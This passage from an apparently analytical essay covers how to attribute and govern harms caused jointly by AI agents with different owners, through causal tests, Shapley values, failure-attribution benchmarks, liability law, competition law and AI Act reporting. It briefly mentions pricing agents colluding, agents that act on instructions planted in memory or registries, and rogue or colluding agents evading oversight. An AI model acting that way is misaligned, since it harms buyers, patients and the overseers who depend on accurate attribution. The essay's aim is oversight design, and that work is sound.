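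Three lessons carry over to AI agents. A very brief pause can help even before anyone understands the problem, if the rule for it is already in place. Owners also need to coordinate with each other when stopping their agents, because a hospital's supply could fail if every supplier's agent withdrew at the first sign of trouble. Finally, heavy activity on a platform doesn't necessarily mean it is working well. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

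The exchange had one place to stop trading and one price to watch, and many groups of agents have neither. The exchanges could cancel absurd trades that evening, but nobody can undo the leak of a document or the completion of a device. Human traders used the pauses to reassess, whereas an agent with a planted instruction saved in its memory may follow it again when it restarts. A circuit breaker triggered by sudden changes would also miss slow harm, such as petrol margins that rise over a year.

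### Deciding what counts as a cause

A five-second pause helped to stop the crash, but the regulators needed almost five months to explain it. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to placing such orders.

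The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Suppose several agents each release waste into a river, and the fish die once the total reaches 100 units. If three agents release 40 units each, removing any one release would leave 80 units and the fish would live, so all three agents caused the harm. If four agents release 40 units each, removing any one release would leave 120 units and the fish would still die. By this test, none of the four caused the harm, even though more waste went into the river.

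Lawyers and philosophers have a test for such cases called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of acts that actually happened and were together enough for the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. With four agents, any three form a sufficient set of 120 units, and removing one of those three leaves 80, which is not enough. Each of the four agents belongs to such a set, so all four are causes.

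The test also works for very small contributions. If 30 agents release 5 units each, any 20 of them reach 100, and every one of the 20 is needed, so all 30 are causes. The test therefore suits harms such as the hospital shortage, where each of a thousand purchases looks trivial. But a fifth agent that adds 5 units to the four releases of 40 isn't a cause, because three of the large releases are enough without it and two are too few even with it. The test only sorts acts into causes and non-causes, so it doesn't measure how much each agent contributed.

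With real agents, an investigator can't just subtract 40 units. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete or replace one event in a recorded run, rerun everything after it, and compare the outcomes. Agents don't always respond the same way, so the investigator needs several reruns to separate the event's effect from chance. Separate owners make this harder, because firm A can't rerun firm D's agent. An outside investigator would need every owner's cooperation and the same version of each agent that took part.

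### Dividing responsibility

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides an outcome among those who produced it. Suppose three agents release 60, 40 and 40 units. Imagine that they release their waste one at a time in random order, and that the whole harm is assigned to whichever agent takes the total to 100. An agent's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders:

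φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S of the other agents, |S| is the number of agents in the group, n is the total number of agents, and v is 1 if a group's releases reach 100 and 0 if they don't.

Three agents can act in six orders. The agent with 60 units brings the total to at least 100 in the four orders in which it does not go first. In the other two, whichever agent goes second does so. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dividing the harm by quantity would give the largest agent only 60/140, or 43%. Its Shapley value is higher because the other two could not have caused the harm without it.

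The owner of the largest agent can reduce this share by splitting it into two identities. If each identity releases 30 units and the other two agents still release 40 each, any three of the four reach 100 but no two do. Each of the four then has a share of 1/4, so the owner's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The owner's agent was also strictly necessary before the split, but neither identity is afterwards. Investigators should therefore combine identities that belong to the same owner before they calculate anything.

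*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, addresses the same trick. It replays a recorded run without each agent in turn, then without all of them, and compares the results. If removing any one agent changes nothing but removing all of them prevents the harm, the difference shows that the agents were interchangeable, but not how much blame each deserves.

Exact Shapley values also require a result for every possible group of agents. With 20 agents there are more than a million groups, and each may need several reruns, so investigators would have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which agents can be added to a group.

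A larger problem is that the shares don't account for knowledge, intent or duty. The agent that released 60 units may have had a permit and no way to know about the others. One of the agents that released 40 may have watched the total rise and timed its release to kill the fish. Their shares would still be 2/3 and 1/6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases responsibility on assigned duty: an agent should be held responsible for missing an error if its job included checking for it, but not merely because it could have caught it.

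*AUDITA* (2026) tested how much duties matter, using groups of agents that solved school mathematics problems. It introduced faults deliberately and replayed the runs to confirm the causes. In 138 of 145 incidents, the agent that solved the problem and the agent that combined the answers shared responsibility, and no incident fitted the pattern of a single culprit. The error in assigning responsibility was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.223 for Shapley values. For AUDITA's own method, it was 0.170 with rules about duties and 0.408 without them. The comparison favours AUDITA, because the reference answers also took duties into account and its method had access to the correct solution to each problem. In a dispute between firms, people would first have to agree on what the duties were.

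### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

Designers can ensure in advance that several agents are able to prevent the harm, instead of dividing blame afterwards. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, call this peer k-oversight. On every path to a harmful outcome, at least k agents must each have, at some point, a strategy that would avoid the harm whatever the others do.

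In one example, six factories act in turn, each dumping one load of waste into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach only two of the lakes, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. Suppose one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can send one of its three loads to each lake. Only two of the other agent's factories can reach any given lake, so no lake then receives more than three loads. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it alone, so the arrangement has 2-oversight.

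Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient procedure that finds such a division or shows that none exists. By their reasoning, 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight against k rogue agents that collude.

The same idea applies to rate limits in the river example. If three agents can release up to 40 units each, any of them can prevent the harm by releasing nothing. With four agents, none can prevent it if the others all release 40. A limit of 33 units each would let any agent prevent the harm again, because the other three could release at most 99. A limit below 25 would make the harm impossible.

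The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the agents act one after another, at most one agent controls each decision, everyone can identify in advance which outcomes are harmful, and each agent can see the current state of the process when it decides. By this definition, the four-firm chain already has 4-oversight because any of the firms could refuse the job, but none does because none can see that the job will produce the dangerous device.

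Somebody must also have the authority to redistribute decisions. A single owner has that authority, but a marketplace could redistribute decisions only within its rules, and under open governance nobody could transfer control of D's machines. Even an agent that can prevent harm may not do so, and agents with the same blind spots may all miss the same danger.

### How well software finds the agent at fault

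Investigators could find causes faster if software could read a trace and identify the failing agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 groups of agents. Three human experts identified the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

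The researchers then had GPT-4o search each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% accuracy compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the roughly 12% from guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and in the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs, and all three correctly identified which agent in one system failed most often.

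These models are now old, and newer methods do better, but finding the exact step that caused a failure is still difficult. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from one step to the next. Its method found the exact step more often than the methods it was compared with, but all of them were still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent. Finding the right agent can also be partly luck. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

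Better training data may help. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When that contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. But each run therefore has only one inserted cause, whereas a joint harm may have several.

Much of the field shares that limitation. The three benchmarks in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) label each failed run with one decisive step and one responsible agent. In the river example with three releases of 40, correcting any one would save the fish, so all three are decisive, and Zhang and colleagues' definition selects whichever came first. With four such releases, the fish would still die if only one were corrected, so none is decisive. Some researchers now question the search for one answer. *CausalLoss-Fin*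 (2026) cites the argument behind another benchmark, MP-Bench, that failures in groups of agents often have several plausible explanations. *DeFA* (2026) points out that even some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

The benchmarks also give the software a log of the whole run, which an investigator of separately owned agents may not have. If C's records are missing, a method that must name an agent could blame D just because D's records are available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that even with a complete log, sorting steps by when they finished can make the last agent to report look responsible for a conflict it did not cause. It recommends that people keep control of the final decision and see enough evidence to challenge it. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured, an operator who automatically quarantined the agent the software named would stop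 the wrong one nearly half the time, leaving the agent at fault running.

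## Assigning responsibility and organising joint oversight

Courts and regulators may have to assign responsibility for a joint harm before anyone has established its cause. Lawmakers wrote most of the available rules for other problems. Product liability law covers injuries from defective goods, competition law covers agreements between rivals, and the EU's AI Act covers incidents in certain high-risk uses, so a joint harm can fall outside all three.

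### Who pays if the device injures someone

Suppose, in the four-firm case, C's agent switches materials to save money, and D's part bursts and injures a passer-by. In the EU, the main law for the passer-by's claim is the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The passer-by has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

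The directive treats software as a product, along with digital manufacturing files, which contain the instructions a machine needs to make an object. D is liable as the maker of the part, and C may be liable as the maker of the cutting file. B's position is less clear, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information, and a simulation result may count as that. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, including products connected to it. If A's drawing counts as a manufacturing file, A can't defend it just by showing that the shape is safe in the standard material.

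Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them without having to work out how much each contributed. If the damages are €400,000, she can collect the full sum from D, which then has to recover C's share under national law. If C is bankrupt, D bears that share too. A firm whose product was defective also can't reduce what it owes her on the grounds that an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by planting an instruction in a supplier's registry entry.

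The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a firm to disclose relevant records, and presumes a defect if the firm refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But a firm can't disclose records it never kept. Srinivasan (2026) therefore proposes that regulators require a record of every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Courts could use these records to decide which firms share liability.

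Many joint harms remain outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Buyers who overpay because pricing agents collude have a purely financial loss, and a hospital that runs out of a material has no defective product to base a claim on. Such claims depend on contracts and national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

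Joint liability protects victims, but may not give each firm enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose the device would cause £10 million of harm, and B could cut the annual chance of that harm by one percentage point with a check that costs £40,000 a year. The check prevents £100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth making. But if the four firms would split the damages equally, the check saves B only £25,000 a year, and B has no financial reason to make it. If a firm that fails to make a required check must instead pay for the whole loss, making the check saves B £100,000 a year. This favours assigning responsibility according to each firm's duties, provided that somebody has set those duties in advance.

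### Who answers for conduct nobody planned

An AI agent can't own money or be a defendant, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Responsibility is easiest to assign when the agent deals with its owner's customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

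*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is closer to joint harm because it involved programs with different owners. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed a placeholder price into its software in case market data ran out. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's exchange cut off the data. The exchange's software then used other customers' bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency, from B2C2's program at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but the court held that it had no right to do so. B2C2's software could not know anything, so the majority considered what its programmer had known when he wrote it, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake.

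This reasoning suits software that always responds to the same input in the same way. But a language-model agent may take a harmful action that nobody ever chose or could have known about. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists unsettled questions, including whether an agent's actions bind its user, how users, developers and intermediaries divide liability, and whether any of them can be criminally liable. The European think tank interface points out that tort law supplies basic principles, but that nobody yet knows how courts will apply them to agents.

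Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents using the law's long experience with people who act for others. Someone who hires a human agent faces three problems: the agent knows more than the employer does, has discretion, and may be disloyal. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these might not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a good reason to hold the owner or developer liable, since they respond to penalties even if the agent doesn't. But an owner can respond only to risks it can discover, and none of the four firms could have seen the device in its own records.

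### Pricing agents and the missing agreement

Competition law deals with price collusion mainly by banning agreements. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. A seller that merely observes its rivals and adapts to them breaks neither rule, even if prices rise. The owners' liability therefore depends largely on how their agents came to charge the same high price.

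| How prices came to be high | Example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree, and software carries out the agreement | Poster sellers on Amazon | Illegal |
| Rivals give private data to the same pricing service | US landlords and RealPage | Often illegal, depending on what they share and agree |
| Rivals use the same software without pooling private data | Hotels in Las Vegas | A US appeals court found no violation |
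| Rivals' agents discuss prices with each other | No decided case | Probably illegal if an owner knew, otherwise unsettled |
| Rivals' agents adapt to each other without communicating | The simulations by Calvano, Fish and Lee | Generally legal |

In the simplest case, two British poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed between themselves not to undercut each other, then used repricing software to make the agreement easier to keep. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod about £163,000 in 2016.

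The recent US cases concern shared software. RealPage recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department sued it in 2024 for using competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may no longer use rivals' current private data to set rents, and any private data from rivals used to train it must be at least 12 months old. The delay makes it harder for landlords to detect and match each other's price cuts. In a case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that the hotels did not restrain competition merely by licensing the same pricing software. A stricter California law, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting its prices. It also reduces what claimants must allege to bring a case.

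Messages between agents raise a different problem, because an owner may not know about them. The EU Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Eturas* offers some guidance. A Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap their discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting, but that sending the message was not enough to prove an agency had read it. Applied to AI agents, this approach would give owners a reason to leave their message logs unread. But in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction or control, for whose conduct the firm is liable. On that view, an owner can't excuse an agreement by saying its agent made it.

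Tacit collusion remains the main gap. Some authorities can act on it without proving an agreement. The CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if its features harm competition, and Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. Either could, in principle, require delays on price changes or a regret audit like the one Hartline and colleagues designed. But these investigations take a long time, and a remedy can backfire. After a CMA study of road fuel, the UK made petrol stations report price changes within 30 minutes, starting in early 2026. This helps drivers and the CMA but also gives rival stations' software the kind of price feed that German stations already had.

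### Reporting incidents under the AI Act

A regulator can't investigate a joint harm that nobody reports. The AI Act's main reporting duty is in Article 73 and falls on providers, the firms that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. An owner that buys its AI agent is normally a deployer instead, while one that builds its own can be both provider and deployer.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an incident counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), and are shortest for disruption of critical infrastructure.

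The four firms probably wouldn't have to report anything, and neither would the owners of the pricing agents. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary design, purchasing or retail pricing. Higher prices are not a listed harm either. AI that protects people from a machine can be high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes functions used only for automation or efficiency. It also moves AI in machinery largely out of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by August 2028. The device could therefore cause a death that no one has to report under Article 73.

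The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports, a few days before Article 73 was due to apply. It left Article 73's start date unchanged but postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 but will have no high-risk systems to cover until those dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, with special rules for systems that public authorities use. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the duty for years, unless one of its frequent updates counts as a significant design change.

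The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue that the draft assumes each incident involves a single system and a single occurrence. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that accumulates over several events. They also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The final guidance had not appeared by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

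The criticism is sound, although the Act's wording is broader than the draft's. "Indirectly" can include harm that passes through another owner's system. The causation test is a greater difficulty. A provider has to report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. In the case of the four releases of waste into the river, each provider could honestly conclude that the fish would have died even without its agent's release. Guidance could solve this by stating that contributing to a joint cause is enough. It could not extend the duty to retail pricing or ordinary design, because guidance can't add uses to the Act's high-risk list.

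Some of the examples that Fernández Ashman and colleagues give are weaker than their argument. The German petrol stations do show an effect between owners. But in the cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, one attacker split the work into tasks for one developer's model, so the attack is evidence about divided tasks rather than separate owners. The case for outside reporting is stronger. The moderator of DseWiki, for example, had nowhere obvious to report the agents' posts. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but the moderator couldn't have known whether a breach had occurred.

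Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty is the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers and commentators disagree about what it covers. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report it. The Act's exemption for systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development may explain some of the doubt (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If serious incidents happen during internal tests, the scope of such exemptions matters as much as the deadlines. By late November 2026,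 the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may help catch compromised agents sooner. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a planted instruction exploited a flaw in C's purchasing software, the software's maker might have to report it before anyone was hurt. The Act wouldn't help with tacit collusion or a shortage, because no product has been attacked in those cases.

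### Several authorities for one harm

A regulator also needs the power to collect records from every owner, and the AI Act divides that power. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most others. If A uses an agent made by a model developer and B builds its own agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises A's supplier and a national authority supervises B. A's national authority supervises A, because A only uses the agent. An investigation of four firms in four countries could therefore involve the AI Office and four national authorities.

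When supervising an AI system, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, demand access to the system and order a firm to keep data. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For a firm with €73 million in annual turnover, that is up to €10,000 a day.

Regulators coordinate much more slowly than AI agents act. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Information that the Office collects under these powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. This protects firms from a general search of their records, but it also means the Office can't simply pass evidence of collusion to a competition authority.

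A single report can be enough if these authorities cooperate. If each of the four firms independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting something odd, there is a 76% chance that at least one will report it, but less than a 1% chance that all four will. The authority that receives the report needs the power to obtain the other three firms' records, or a quick way to ask another authority for them.

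### What governments and institutes propose

The broadest plan comes from the memo that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in September 2026, based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the memo sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: standard agent identifiers, model registries and other infrastructure for attribution.
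- Evaluate: tests and sandboxes in which agents interact with other systems, to look for conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI systems.
- Report: ways to identify and report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise: liability, insurance and procurement standards that reward responsible behaviour.

The plan covers the main stages of oversight, but someone must be responsible for most of its tasks. A registry needs an operator, and automatic containment requires someone with authority over every agent involved. In its seminar announcement *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation asks which actors are best placed to carry out each task.

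Insurance may be the weakest part of the plan for joint harm. An insurer can price a risk if it has records of past losses and the losses are mostly independent. Joint harm often meets neither condition. One fault in a shared model, for example, can affect thousands of policyholders at once. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks. If such exclusions become common, insurance will reward individual owners for being careful but do little about harm they cause together.

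Another proposal aims to make firms less reluctant to keep records. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes safe harbours that would reduce liability for deployers who log and disclose their agents' activity. Without a safe harbour, C's log is mainly evidence against C, because it shows the change of material. A safe harbour would need limits, or a careless firm could reduce its liability just by keeping good records. It could cover only harm that a firm could not reasonably have foreseen, and require the log to contain the shared fields that investigators need.

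Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses the organisation that deploys an agent. It would help each of the four firms run its own agent well, but good practice at each firm did not prevent the device.

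The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026, brings together the competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators. Such a forum is well suited to overseeing joint harm because a single incident can concern several regulators. For example, colluding agents that exchange customers' data would concern both the competition regulator and the data protection regulator. But each regulator can use only its own legal powers.

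Tomašev and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for governing the environment in which agents operate. Two of its four layers concern institutions. The market-design layer controls where and how agents trade. It includes markets partly closed to the outside, identities and reputations for agents, circuit breakers, and charges for activity that burdens others. The regulatory layer adds liability, standards, insurance, international coordination, and measures to prevent any one party from controlling too much of the network.

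Charges could help with a harm that liability hardly addresses. Suppose a material runs short once total orders reach 150 kg, and each further kilogram costs patients £500. A charge that rises as orders approach that limit would make agents postpone less urgent purchases, without anyone having to prove who caused the shortage. But the operator would have to know the right price, and the hospital would also have to pay the charge unless it were exempt. Charges also do nothing about a harmful combination that nobody recognises.

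### Public authority, platform rules or shared standards

These proposals rely on three basic arrangements, which differ most in whom they cover and who can compel an owner to do anything.

| | Public authority | Platform rules | Voluntary shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Owners and developers within the scope of the law | Owners whose agents use the platform | Owners who choose to join |
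| Who pays | Taxpayers, or firms through fees and recovered costs | The platform's customers, through its charges | Members, largely in staff time |
| Who can compel | The authority, through inspections, orders and fines | The operator, by suspending accounts or holding payments | Nobody, but members can refuse to deal with outsiders |
| What happens in the four-firm case | It can demand all the records if it has a reason to look | It can see and stop the job if all four firms deal through it | The records match, but nobody has to compare them |

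A public authority is the only one of the three that can act against an owner who refuses to cooperate. It usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it needs technical staff who can understand the records. It doesn't have to rely on taxes alone, since the Omnibus lets the AI Office recover from a non-compliant firm the full cost of supervision and enforcement in its case. Searches that find nothing still need other funding.

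An authority can also provide a place for joint tests. The Omnibus requires every EU country to have, by 2 August 2027, at least one AI regulatory sandbox where providers test systems under supervision. Countries may share one, and the AI Office may set up its own for the systems it supervises. The rules don't require rival owners to test their agents together, but a publicly supervised sandbox would solve one of their problems, agreeing on an operator they all trust.

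Platform operators can act much faster, since they already see the transactions and can hold them back, but they may have little incentive to. Suppose a marketplace handles 50,000 jobs a year and spends £1 million on monitoring, or £20 per job. If one job in 100,000 causes £10 million of harm, the expected harm is £100 per job, so monitoring is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the harm. But the victims are outsiders, and the firms that pay the £20 can move to a cheaper marketplace without monitoring. The operator may even profit from collusion. If it takes 10% of each sale and colluding agents raise a price from £100 to £110 without losing many buyers, its income per sale rises from £10 to £11.

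Regulators can correct this by making operators responsible for the risks on their platforms. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce certain risks and submit to audits. The Omnibus makes those assessments the first step in examining AI systems built into such platforms. But a specialist marketplace for workshop jobs would be far too small to qualify, so these rules would not cover the four firms.

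Voluntary standards are the easiest arrangement to start and can apply across borders without a treaty. *Governing AI Agents*, a policy paper, recommends developing identification and attribution standards through an open process, and asks AI laboratories and major deployers to make voluntary commitments that outsiders verify. Verification helps detect owners who break their commitments, but it doesn't cover those who never join. Standards are most useful in support of the other two arrangements, because neither a regulator nor an operator can link records that share no common information.

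The right mix of oversight depends on the level of shared governance. Under federated governance, the platform can do most of the oversight, with an authority checking that it does so. Under open governance, only public authorities can compel anyone to act, and they first have to find the agent's owner. The services that these agents depend on, such as payment firms, cloud providers and registries, are easier to find, so an authority could require them to keep records and block agents on request.

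### Objections to joint oversight

Joint oversight can become surveillance, because the records that would expose the four firms' customer would also show what millions of ordinary people buy, ask and read through their agents. AI Frontiers acknowledges that agent identifiers may expose sensitive information, especially in central registries, and proposes asking for identification only where the activity warrants it. People need identification to open a bank account, for example, but not to pay cash. This protects most everyday activity, but joint harm can consist entirely of low-risk steps, and none of the four orders would have required identification by that standard. A better compromise is for owners to keep their own records for a limited time, and for an authority to combine these records only when it has specific grounds and independent permission. This protects privacy, but it means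 the authority will find some harms late or not at all.

Small firms may struggle with the burden. A logging system that costs £20,000 a year adds 40p to each job at a firm with 50,000 jobs and £40 at one with 500. To address this concern, the EU's Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller companies, lowers the maximum fines for medium-sized ones and gives both priority in the AI Office's sandbox. Exemptions create gaps, though, and all four firms in the example could be small. It would be safer to give every small firm a light duty, such as passing on the job identifier and storing hashes, and to let its platform or software supplier carry it out.

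Another objection is that the rules would come before the harm. There is no well-documented case of agents with different owners deliberately attacking someone together, and Reid and colleagues found few organisations that deliberately connect their agents. Early rules can also be badly prepared, and EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But nobody can create records of an incident after it has happened, and shared systems take years to build. The US completed the Consolidated Audit Trail 14 years after the Flash Crash. The objection is stronger against bans and licences than against common identifiers, basic logs and incident reporting, which are useful even if joint harm stays rare. Each new duty could also have a review date, by which its supporters would have to show that it had helped to find something.

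Owners in other countries pose the hardest problem for any national scheme. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agents to ships, which broadcast their identity and location and operate under international law. It suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of commitments led by the G7 countries, as starting points. But many shipowners avoid strict rules by registering their ships in countries with light supervision. Inspectors can still examine those ships when they enter port, whereas an agent never has to pass through such a checkpoint, and its owner can launch a new copy in another country within minutes.

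The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU and foreign firms whose systems' output is used there. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim compensation from the importer of a foreign manufacturer's product or, failing that, from certain other firms in the supply chain. If C were outside the EU, D or an importer might have to pay for C's mistake and then try to recover the money from C abroad. This gives European firms a reason to refuse work from foreign agents whose owners they can't identify, but it doesn't help people harmed in countries without such rules.
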